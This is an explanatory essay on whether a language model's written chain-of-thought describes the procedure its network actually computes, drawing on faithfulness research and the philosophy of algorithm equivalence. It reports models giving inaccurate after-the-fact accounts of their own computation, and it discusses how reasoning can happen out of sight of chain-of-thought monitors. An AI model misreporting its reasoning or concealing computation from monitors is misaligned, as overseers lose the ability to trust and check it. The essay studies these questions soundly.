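# Is a Language Model's Stated Reasoning the Same Procedure as Its Computation?

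## What is being compared when a model shows its reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how text continues. Many current models write out reasoning steps, called a chain-of-thought, before they answer. These steps, read as ordinary English, describe a procedure. The network also carries out a procedure, which consists of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Whether the two procedures are the same depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on what makes any two procedures count as the same, which is an older problem in computer science and the study of the mind.

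*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school exercise that asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to reach 30. These steps give the reader a clear idea of how the model got 30, but the model may have computed it differently. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025, and counted 217 whose central claims depend on the written steps matching the internal computation.

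### From text to the next token

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how language models generate text using tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The vectors pass through the layers of the network, which then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of these tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

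A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to the next token. The network's internal states, or activations, are the numbers it computes during that run. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, these states form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. Northeastern's *Week 1* course notes include an example in which a model predicts "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". Converting the states from earlier layers into words gives "thing", "jazz" and "horn" before "trumpet". A single pass therefore has stages, although, according to the notes, seeing a word at some layer doesn't show that the network uses it.

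Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a one-line rule:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(k) is the text after k new tokens, M is the network, and ⊕ means "add to the end". The next pass receives only the text. Real systems cache some internal states to save time, but a fresh run over the same tokens would rebuild everything in the cache.

In a transformer, information can move up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but not back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can therefore reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point, which is why Levy and colleagues regard the tokens as the working state of a computation.

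### Three things "the actual computation" can mean

The phrase "what the model actually computed" has at least three meanings, and the same chain-of-thought can match the computation under one meaning but not another.

A model's computation can mean what happens in one forward pass. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a pass has a fixed number of sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in terms of circuits, which get wider with longer inputs but never deeper. Within that limit, a pass can still do several steps of work without writing anything down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this implicit reasoning from the explicit reasoning a model writes out. In the triangle example, the written line would be the same whether the pass that wrote "13" worked out the square root of 169 or retrieved 13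 because 5, 12 and 13 are a stock set of sides in textbooks.

A model's "computation" can also mean the whole generation, including every pass and the tokens that link them. On this reading the written steps are part of the computation, so the two can't be compared as if they were wholly separate. For some tasks the model needs these steps. He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members. With a chain that recorded the running product, the models solved the task at every length tested. When the chain was erased, accuracy fell to chance. Their proofs about such tasks hold whether or not a human can understand the chain, so they show that the tokens contribute to the computation, but not whether they contribute in the way an English reader would assume.

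The phrase can also mean whatever produced the final answer token. That token comes from a single pass over the question and the finished chain. In the triangle case, the last pass may only copy the 30 from the line above. If so, the interesting question is how the pass that first wrote 30 arrived at it. That pass may have added the three written lengths, or it may have computed 30 directly from the question, in which case the chain could have contained almost anything.

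Some of the disagreement about chain-of-thought looks smaller once we distinguish computation across the whole generation from computation inside each forward pass. Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks force models to use the text as working memory, which is a claim about the whole generation. Levy and colleagues stress that most of the computation inside each pass does not appear in the text. Both claims can be true, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the text may omit relevant reasoning.

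### Reasoning before an answer, explanation after it

A model can also give an account of its reasoning afterwards, if asked. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal states found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

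Barez and colleagues list this among the failures of chain-of-thought, but the explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce that answer. At best, it could have accurately described how the model produced it. Reasoning written before the answer is different in kind, because the pass that produces the answer takes that reasoning as input.

Reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer, but it may not. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain-of-thought that is part of the computation from rationalisation, where the answer is in effect already fixed.

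A model's written steps can read as if they led to its answer even when the answer would have been the same without them. The steps come before the answer whether or not the answer depends on them, so experimenters edit or remove the steps and check whether the answer changes.

### Function, algorithm, program

Whether two procedures are the same depends on the level at which we describe them. One example is sorting the list 3, 1, 4, 2.

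The coarsest level is the function, which specifies the output for each input. Here the input 3, 1, 4, 2 gives the output 1, 2, 3, 4. The next level down is the algorithm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Mergesort splits the list into 3, 1 and 4, 2, sorts each half to get 1, 3 and 2, 4, and then merges the halves. Quicksort picks an item, say 3, puts the smaller items (1, 2) on one side and the larger (4) on the other, and repeats this within each side. Both return the same list, but one can check that their steps differ, since only mergesort compares 4 with 2.

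The finest level is the particular program. In *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, Yanofsky (2010) imagines Ann and Bob each writing a mergesort. Their programs might differ in the order of two unrelated operations, but most people would say they had written the same algorithm. Yanofsky therefore treats an algorithm as a class of sufficiently similar programs, and a function as a class of algorithms that give the same results.

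Whether two procedures are similar enough to count as the same depends on grain, meaning how much detail a description includes and therefore which differences matter. Yanofsky grants that the choice of grain is partly subjective, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that people can reasonably disagree about whether two particular programs implement the same algorithm.

A language model's final answer belongs to the level of the function, and the network with all its trained numbers is something like the program. The procedure described in the reasoning text sits between them. The question is whether the network's computation, described at the text's level of detail, has the same steps. The text can describe the same procedure even though it is in English and the network works in numbers, since one algorithm can run on silicon chips or on paper. It also doesn't have to mention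 every multiplication in the network when it says something like "add the three sides".

### Faithful, plausible, valid

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons that come with it.

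Trace validity is a third property: whether the written steps are a correct derivation of the answer, whatever caused the answer. A program can sometimes check this. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) did so for models that write out the steps of a known search algorithm, by replaying each step and flagging illegal ones. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did it for synthetic school mathematics problems. Their checker confirms that

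- every quantity a step uses has a definition earlier in the trace,
- each definition draws on exactly the quantities the problem prescribes,
- the arithmetic is right, and
- the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for.

The second check fails a step that adds the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the same value as the right one. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models only on valid traces, but on the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had no fault in syntax or arithmetic, so a casual reader could easily miss the error. These results don't measure faithfulness, as the paper makes clear, because an invalid trace might accurately record a muddled computation that reached the right answer by luck.

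Each of the three properties can occur without the other two. Suppose the question is the average speed of a car that drives out at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends longer on the slow leg. The cases below are invented.

| What the model writes | What the network did | Which property holds |
|---|---|---|
| "50, because answers to questions like this are usually round numbers." | Favoured a round number | Faithful only |
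| "The average of 40 and 60 is 50, so 50." | Copied 50 from a hint in the question | Plausible only |
| "2·40·60/(40+60) = 48", with no explanation | Retrieved 48 from a near-identical textbook problem | Valid only, for a reader who doesn't know the formula |

The most important case here is a chain that is plausible and valid but still unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu under which an explanation can be objectively correct and yet fail to describe the model, because the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. The triangle chain would be such a case if the network had simply retrieved 30.

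Barez and colleagues treat soundness, roughly the correctness of the reasoning, as one of four requirements for a faithful chain-of-thought, along with causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness. They concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. This seems right, and it counts against including soundness at all, because a model that adds wrongly and writes down the same wrong addition has described its computation accurately.

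Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use stand-ins that rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. Someone with access to the network can record every internal number but can't read off which procedure those numbers amount to. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the tests it reviewed look only at outputs, and so measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences may favour explanations that sound good over ones that are accurate.

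### Why equal outputs do not settle the question

If the stated procedure and the network's computation, in one of its three senses, are described at the same level of detail, are they the same algorithm or two different algorithms that reach the same answer?

Two procedures can give the same answers and still be different algorithms. Mergesort and quicksort, for example, return the same result for every possible list, a relation called extensional equivalence. So even a complete record of a model's answers, which no one has, would not show whether its stated reasoning is the same procedure as its computation. Yanofsky adds in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* that no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function.

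Someone who reads a single chain-of-thought has much less evidence, only one question and one answer. For the triangle, a model could get 30 by using Pythagoras' theorem, recalling a stored fact about 5, 12 and 13, or copying a hint of "30". Changing the question can rule some of these out. If the legs are 5 and 13, the third side is about 13.93, and a network that had only stored the textbook triples would get it wrong. A model that gets it right must be doing more than recalling stored triples, but it might still approximate the root by a method unrelated to the one it wrote down. Distinguishing that method from the written one requires evidence about the intermediate steps.

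## Reasoning text as a record, a working state or an explanation

People read a chain-of-thought in at least three ways: as a record of what the model did, as the working state of a computation that is still running, or as an explanation of the answer. Each reading implies a different standard for judging whether the stated procedure is the same as the computation.

### The record reading

Most readers probably start by taking reasoning text as a record of how the model reached its answer. The steps come in order and in the first person, with apparent self-corrections, and Levy and colleagues point out that such text invites this reading. Some people who build the models talk this way too. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a reporter asks Sébastien Bubeck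 of OpenAI whether the model had help from other software. He answers that the company released the chain-of-thought and "you can just go and look at it", but OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

If the text is a record, "same procedure" means that every written step corresponds to something the network did, in the same order, and that the text leaves out no step of comparable size. The text can meet this standard even if no later computation depends on it.

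Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that models produce such records. He told Quanta Magazine that describing the steps before giving a solution is much harder than guessing the solution, given how language models learn. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that developers evaluate a chain-of-thought by its answer, which a model can reach without following the written steps. This is a reason not to assume that the record is accurate, but it doesn't show that it's wrong. On a hard problem, writing down real intermediate results may be the surest way to get the right answer, because later passes can use them.

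### The working-state account

Levy and colleagues focus on what the tokens do rather than how they look. In their update rule, each pass receives only the text so far and adds one token. They compare this to a person solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person might do several calculations in their head and write only the result, or use abbreviations nobody else would understand. An observer who read the board as ordinary prose could therefore badly misjudge what the person was doing.

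The memory wipe makes the passes sound more isolated than they are. In a shorter version of the paper, Levy and colleagues add that the person should reread the board from the beginning before each interval, reconstructing the mental work behind every word. Similarly, a later pass in a transformer can use intermediate results from earlier positions even if the model never wrote them down. The tokens fully determine those results, but someone reading the English can't see them.

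Their main example is a simple program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It starts with C(0) = 1, and each later number is a sum of products of earlier ones:

C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

To find the sixth number, the program adds one number to its state in each cycle:

- C(0) = 1
- C(1) = 1·1 = 1
- C(2) = 1·1 + 1·1 = 2
- C(3) = 1·2 + 1·1 + 2·1 = 5
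- C(4) = 1·5 + 1·2 + 2·1 + 5·1 = 14
- C(5) = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

Only the results go into the state, which ends up as 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needed the first five numbers to compute the last, but Levy and colleagues say we wouldn't naturally call them an explanation of how it got 42.

The list doesn't even show which rule the program used, because two other standard formulas give the same sequence. One multiplies the latest number, C(n), by 2(2n+1)/(n+2) to get the next. The other computes each number from its position alone, as (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!). If someone changed the 5 to a 10 just before the program computed the next number, the three methods would give different results.

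| Method | Next number after 1, 1, 2, 5 | Next number after 1, 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | 14 | 24 |
| Multiply the latest number by 14/5 | 14 | 28 |
| Formula based on position | 14 | 14 |

A program that uses the position formula needs the written numbers only to count them. The same text can therefore be essential working state for one program and little more than a tally for another. Similarly, *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) allows that later passes in a language model can use a written step but might not.

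Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes two numbers in each cycle but writes down only the second. It would finish in three cycles, with 1, 5 and 42 on the board.

In another version of the example, every written number is ten too high, so the state is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. To extend 11, 11, 12, 15, the program subtracts ten from each number to recover 1, 1, 2, 5, applies the sum of products to get 14, and writes 24. At the end it subtracts ten from 52 and reports 42. A reader who applied the same rule to the numbers as written would get 594 instead of 24. Levy and colleagues think words could work this way too, so that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

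### Does a text that leaves the computation open fail to explain it?

Laid out in steps, the argument against reading the text as an explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Only the tokens persist from one pass to the next.
2. The tokens therefore need to hold only what later passes require, and can omit the work that produced them.
3. Different computations can produce the same tokens.
4. A model can use tokens in a way that differs from their meaning in English.
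5. So the reasoning text does not explain the computation.

The first premise is true of standard transformers, given that each pass can rebuild the earlier internal states. The second follows from it, although a text that only needs to hold results may hold more. The Catalan example proves the third. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise, because every description leaves some details unspecified. A description of mergesort explains how a program sorted a list, even if it doesn't specify which half the program sorted first. If an explanation had to determine the whole computation, only a complete list of the network's operations would qualify, and nobody could understand such a list.

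The list of Catalan numbers contains no operations, which also makes the argument look stronger than it is. A chain-of-thought would more likely include a line such as "1·5 + 1·2 + 2·1 + 5·1 = 14", which describes only one of the three methods in the table. That description could be false, since a program that used the position formula could print the same line. But the existence of such programs doesn't make the description false of this one, and someone would have to examine the program to find out.

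The third premise supports only the weaker conclusion that a reader can't establish from the text alone how the model computed its answer. Levy and colleagues rely on earlier experiments for the claim that reasoning text is unfaithful. They list this claim among the facts that their account should accommodate, so the account can't be independent evidence for it.

A text can also be both working state and an explanation. A pupil who multiplies 23 by 14 on paper writes 92 and 230, then adds them to get 322. The pupil needs the two partial products to continue, and a teacher can see the method from them. Levy and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that training on human language may incline models to use words in their ordinary senses. They also expect the two roles to conflict, because the state most useful to the model may be hard for a person to read.

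### Do models write in a private code?

The fourth premise describes a possibility, and how often it occurs is an empirical question. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a reason to expect models to use words with their ordinary meanings. Models first learn to predict text that humans wrote, and using words as humans do helps with that task. The paper adds that heavy training on solving problems could weaken this tendency. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a test of a model's design. Tokens pass if the model learned them from human-understandable material and its developers haven't directly repurposed them to carry another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, so a model can pass even if that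 training has made its text illegible.

More direct evidence comes from giving one model's reasoning to another. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, did this with five models, after using a separate model to remove explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning. On 100 medical calculation problems, agreement between models rose from 25% to as high as 66% when they were given the same reasoning, and they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. OpenThinker-7B, a small model, got 24% of the problems right with its own reasoning and 44% with reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, which got 43% itself.

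If GPT-OSS-20B had been writing numbers ten too high, its text should have misled the other model. At least three of the five models come from the Qwen family and might share some conventions, but GPT-OSS-20B comes from OpenAI. The results make it unlikely that these models use a wholly private code, though a model might still also use its own text in ways that others can't. Other researchers have trained models to answer correctly after meaningless traces.

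Under the working-state account, the stated reasoning and the computation are the same procedure only if later forward passes use the written steps in their ordinary meaning and in the way the text describes. It doesn't matter how the network produced each step.

### The explanation account

An explanation can leave out more than a record can, but it has to identify what mattered to the answer. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the computation, which is roughly a simpler causal model that fits the detailed one. They break this down into four conditions:

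- Causal relevance: each step matters to the conclusion. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the reasoning. In the triangle problem, suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model goes through the usual steps but copies 32 as its answer. The steps were not the real reason for the answer.
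- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause. In the same case, it would have to mention the line in the prompt.
- Soundness: the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning in the field, such as logic or the law.

Barez and colleagues call the conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that soundness is not a strict requirement. A chain can meet some conditions and fail others. In one of their examples, a model writes that the hypotenuse is 16 but then adds 13 to the other two sides. This violates relevance, completeness and soundness, but the conclusion may still depend on the chain, because the model can still use the faulty step to reach it. If a model takes a shortcut it doesn't mention, its chain must fail completeness but may meet the other conditions.

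The test for relevance can also miss steps that contributed. Barez and colleagues describe networks with several routes to the same result, where one route takes over when another is blocked. Such a network might use a written step in the normal run and still give the same answer after someone changes that step.

They concede that a faithful text need not report every internal computation or map onto the network one to one, and that an idealised causal model is enough. This partly answers the worry about missing work in the Catalan example, since unwritten arithmetic between 5 and 14 is not automatically a fault. But it doesn't settle which causes are critical. A teacher checking whether a pupil can calculate square roots cares whether the 13 came from memory, while someone who only wants the perimeter doesn't.

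Barez and colleagues are concerned because many researchers already rely on these texts as explanations. Of the 217 papers in their survey that assume the written steps match the internal computation, 186 built a method on that assumption and 31 used it in an argument about safety or deployment. Another 152 presented the text to people as an explanation without building on it. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers relied on the assumption, as did 14 of 37 in autonomous systems and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The overall share did not decline between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The overall figures are estimates because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, many of them chosen for containing words like "interpretability". Barez and colleagues checked the papers from the three high-stakes fields further, partly by hand, but those groups are small.

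In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a more specific kind of explanation, which describes AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing that the third side is 13 or having the goal of finding the perimeter. He uses the idea broadly enough that a system doesn't need a mind to have such attitudes, and even a thermostat has something like a goal. He aims for "thought logging", a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. Reason logging would also record which attitudes led to which others, and mechanism logging would add the internal processes behind them.

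Chalmers treats a chain of thought as partial evidence for a thought log at best, although it looks like one because it already consists of sentences. It can misstate the model's reasons, it probably omits important attitudes, and it is informative mainly about systems that reason by writing such chains. In the triangle example, "the third side is 13" would belong in the thought log, "because its square is 169" in the reason log, and how the network got from 169 to 13 in the mechanism log. The text could be right about the belief and the reason without describing the mechanism.

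### Between tokens and within a token

The between-token procedure consists of the intermediate results the model writes and how later ones depend on earlier ones. The within-token procedure is what happens inside a single forward pass. A text can match the between-token procedure and contain no information about the within-token one. The Catalan program writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and uses all four numbers to get 14, but the list doesn't show how it combined them.

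Writing more steps puts more of the computation in the text, but some of it always remains unwritten. If a model writes "5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14", the products being added are in the text, but a forward pass still has to compute 14 from them. Describing that pass would take more tokens, each produced by another forward pass. So no chain-of-thought can be a complete record of the computation, and any reasonable standard for calling the two the same procedure has to allow some omissions.

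Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much can happen out of sight. Their "opaque serial depth" is the length of the longest chain of operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can carry out between readable tokens. They count simple operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

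11,322 + 20·log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. This comes to 11,662 at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. An operation here is something like one addition, so the figure doesn't mean that a pass can carry out thousands of steps of argument. It does leave room for a calculation or shortcut that the text doesn't mention.

Sheffield and colleagues, who use a similar measure, find that depth has grown slowly in open models and mostly follows the number of layers. Depth could rise sharply in designs that feed internal vectors from one pass into the next, alongside the tokens or instead of them. Such models could carry out, without any text, long series of steps that current models have to write down.

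Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat internal states as the main object of study by default. Wang compares this view with two rivals, one that attributes reasoning to the written text and another that attributes it to extra computing time, whatever form it takes. Part of Wang's evidence is that researchers can improve a model's reasoning by altering its internal states directly. But a written token can affect later passes only through internal states, so altering them would work even if the model wrote down and used every intermediate result. This evidence alone therefore doesn't show that the reasoning happens outside the text. Wang accepts that the text can be part of the reasoning when a task forces the model to rely on written steps, and calls for experiments that vary text and internal states separately while holding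 the amount of computation fixed.

A line of reasoning can describe both the between-token procedure and the within-token procedure. "Taking the square root of 169 gives 13" is accurate about the between-token procedure if the model got 13 from the 169 it had written and then used 13 in the final sum. Suppose the network recalled from memory that 13 squared is 169. The line is then also accurate about the within-token procedure if "taking the square root" includes recalling the answer. If the phrase means calculating the root, the line misdescribes that procedure, even though its numbers are right.

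## When two programs count as the same algorithm

Whether recalling a square root counts as "taking" it depends on what makes two procedures the same. Computer scientists have argued about this for decades and still don't agree, even though their case is easier because they can read both programs line by line.

Some researchers want a standard for "same algorithm" that is stricter than equal outputs but looser than identical code. Mergesort and quicksort give the same outputs even though they are different algorithms, and adding a comment to a program changes its code without changing its algorithm.

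### Shore's request

*The prospects for mathematical logic in the twenty-first century*, by Buss, Kechris and colleagues, reports a panel discussion from June 2000. One panellist, the logician Richard Shore, asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" and a conclusive argument for it. He wanted a precise equivalence relation on programs that would allow programs in different languages to express the same algorithm, and programs that compute the same function to express different ones. He listed this among three problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky".

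An equivalence relation on programs has three properties. Every program is equivalent to itself. If A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A. And if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C, which is called transitivity. Such a relation sorts programs into groups that don't overlap, and each group could count as one algorithm.

In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky groups similar programs in this way and compares the groups to the logician Gottlob Frege's definition of 42 as the collection of all sets with 42 members. Yanofsky counts a program as essentially the same after a programmer swaps the order of unrelated operations, takes the last round out of a loop and writes it separately, or splits a loop that does two unrelated jobs into two loops. The proposal covers only a limited class of programs, and Yanofsky doubts that the list of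 permitted changes is final.

Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no relation can do what Shore wanted. They consider only programs that do a limited amount of work at each step and don't interact with anything else while running. If no relation works for these, none will work for a wider class.

### Euclid's algorithm by division and by subtraction

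The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 48 and 18 it is 6. Euclid's algorithm finds it by replacing the pair with smaller and smaller pairs. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps the smaller number and the remainder as the new pair. When there is no remainder, the smaller number is the answer. A version closer to what Euclid wrote repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal.

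Blass and colleagues add a version that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. For example, 48 is 12 more than 2·18 but only 6 less than 3·18, so this version uses 6 instead of 12.

| Version | Pairs on the way from 48 and 18 to the answer 6 |
|---|---|
| Division | (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) |
| Subtraction | (48, 18), (30, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6), (6, 6) |
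| Nearest multiple | (48, 18), (18, 6) |

The division and subtraction versions look like the same procedure if we compare only their remainders, because every pair in the division run also appears in the subtraction run. But they can take very different numbers of steps, which is a reason to count them as two procedures. For 1,000,001 and 2, the division version needs two divisions and the subtraction version needs 500,001 subtractions. A child who has learned to subtract but not to divide can carry out only the subtraction version. Yet Blass and colleagues expect most mathematicians to call either one the Euclidean algorithm. People also give that name to the nearest-multiple version, even though its intermediate states may all be different.

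Blass and colleagues think a fourth method is a different algorithm, though they don't guarantee that everyone would agree. It keeps both original numbers and tests a candidate answer, starting with the smaller number. Whenever the candidate fails to divide one of the originals, the remainder becomes the new candidate. For 48 and 18, the candidates are 18, 12 and 6, the same as the smaller numbers in the division run. But for 29 and 21, the division version produces 21, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, while the fourth method produces 21, 8, 5, 1 if it checks 21 before 29. Methods built on different ideas can therefore produce the same numbers for some inputs, and versions that share a name don't always do so.

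The comparison also depends on the machine. On a very simple computer that stores numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions can become the same program. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, uses a similar pair to argue that algorithms are not groups of equivalent programs. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the division version, but the reverse is not true, because a program can find remainders by long division, for example. The two sets of programs therefore overlap without being identical, which is impossible for groups of equivalent programs.

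Everyday speech has a similar asymmetry. Someone who finally understands a detailed program B might say that B is just the same as the simpler A. Blass and colleagues point out that nobody would say A is just the same as B, and that the speaker, if pressed, would probably concede that B only implements A.

### Behavioural equivalence

Gurevich's theory of step-by-step algorithms gives one precise definition of equivalence. It describes an algorithm by its possible states, its possible initial states, and its transition function, the rule that takes each state to the next. Two algorithms are behaviourally equivalent if all three are the same.

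Behavioural equivalence is too strict a test for most purposes. The division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm fail it at the first step, since one goes from (48, 18) to (18, 12) and the other to (30, 18). Even renaming a variable breaks the equivalence, because the names are part of the state. Blass and colleagues therefore treat behavioural equivalence as sufficient, but not necessary, for two programs to be the same algorithm.

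The relation also leaves out what happens inside a single step. Their example is a decision tree, in which the answer to each yes-or-no question determines the next question. Six answers lead to one of 64 outcomes, and the whole tree contains 63 questions. One program evaluates only the six questions on its path. Another evaluates all 63 and looks up the outcome in a table with 2^63 entries, one for each possible set of answers. If each program does all this in one step, the two are behaviourally equivalent. To distinguish them, one has to describe the programs in more detail, for instance by recording which questions each one evaluated.

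The same would happen with language models if we defined the state as the text and a step as one forward pass. Two models that always chose the same next token would then be behaviourally equivalent, even if they computed it differently inside each pass.

### Disagreement, purpose and gradual change

Blass and colleagues give three main reasons for denying that Shore's relation exists. One is that competent people disagree, as they do over Euclid's algorithm. People may also have a stake in the answer. The inventor of an algorithm is more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the two versions are the same.

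Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, call this a weak argument, because people are bound to disagree without a precise definition. This seems right. They may also be disagreeing only about how much detail should count, rather than about the programs. For example, two people can disagree over Euclid's algorithm even if they agree on every pair of numbers in the table.

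Purpose is a stronger ground, because one person can reasonably give different answers for different purposes. In an example from Blass and colleagues, program Q turns one text into another, and program P processes the result. A programmer could run Q to the end, store its output and give that to P, or start P and rerun Q every time P needs another character. Storing the text is fast but can take a lot of memory, while rerunning Q saves memory but can take time proportional to the square of the input's length. The choice is an implementation detail if time and memory are plentiful, but if they are scarce, it makes sense to speak of two algorithms. A mathematician who wants to extend a method to new objects may care only about the idea behind it.

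Similarly, one model might write down 169 and read it back, while another adds 25 and 144 again in a later pass. This difference hardly matters to someone checking the geometry, but it is the main thing to find out when asking whether the answer depends on the written text.

The remaining reason is that sameness may not be transitive, even for one person with one purpose. Blass and colleagues connect the two decision-tree programs by a series of intermediate programs. Program k starts by asking the first k questions, counting down from the top of the tree. It looks up in a table how far those answers lead, then asks any remaining questions one at a time.

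| k | Questions asked in one run | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 128 |
| 15 | 17 | 32,768 |
| 31 | 32 | about 2 billion |
| 63 | 63 | about 9 quintillion |

Raising k by one adds at most one question to a run, so a reasonable person might call each program a variant of the one before, although someone with limited memory might disagree because the table also doubles. But if each program is the same algorithm as the next, then by transitivity k = 1 is the same algorithm as k = 63, which few people would accept.

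A programmer can also change quicksort in a series of small steps. Quicksort splits a list around an item called the pivot, and a common variant uses the middle value of a sample of three. The programmer could enlarge the sample to five, then seven, until it includes the whole list. Blass and colleagues say that finding the first pivot is then practically as hard as sorting. That overstates the difficulty, since there are ways to find a middle value that are faster than sorting, but the program is no longer much like ordinary quicksort.

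The clearest series of programs linking two algorithms comes from how Blass sorts exam papers. He divides them into small piles, sorts each pile by inserting one paper at a time, then merges the piles in pairs. Forty papers, for example, make eight piles of five. The method is mergesort if each pile has one paper and insertion sort if all forty are in a single pile, and textbooks treat these as different algorithms.

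These are versions of the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. There can still be heaps, and mergesort and insertion sort can still be different algorithms, but a precise relation can't agree with ordinary judgement at every point in the series. For example, "asks the same questions in the same order" is precise and transitive, but it separates k = 1 from k = 2, which many people would call the same.

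### Narrower relations and distances

One response is to define a relation for a small class of programs and not expect it to be perfect. Bergstra and Middelburg do this for programs that read and set single bits, jump forward and stop. They count two of these programs as the same algorithm if a combination of the following changes turns one into the other:

- replacing the program with one that behaves identically when it runs,
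- swapping 0 and 1 throughout for a bit that holds an intermediate result,
- renumbering the places that hold intermediate results, and
- exchanging two successive instructions whose order never matters.

Suppose two programs check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, each using a single bit to keep track. The bit is 1 for "odd so far" in one program and 1 for "even so far" in the other. Swapping the bit's two values turns one program into the other, so they count as the same algorithm. Similarly, a network could follow a written procedure while representing the number 13 in an unusual internal code.

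Bergstra and Middelburg are unsure whether removing an instruction that can't affect the output changes the algorithm. The same doubt arises about a chain-of-thought with a line that nothing later uses.

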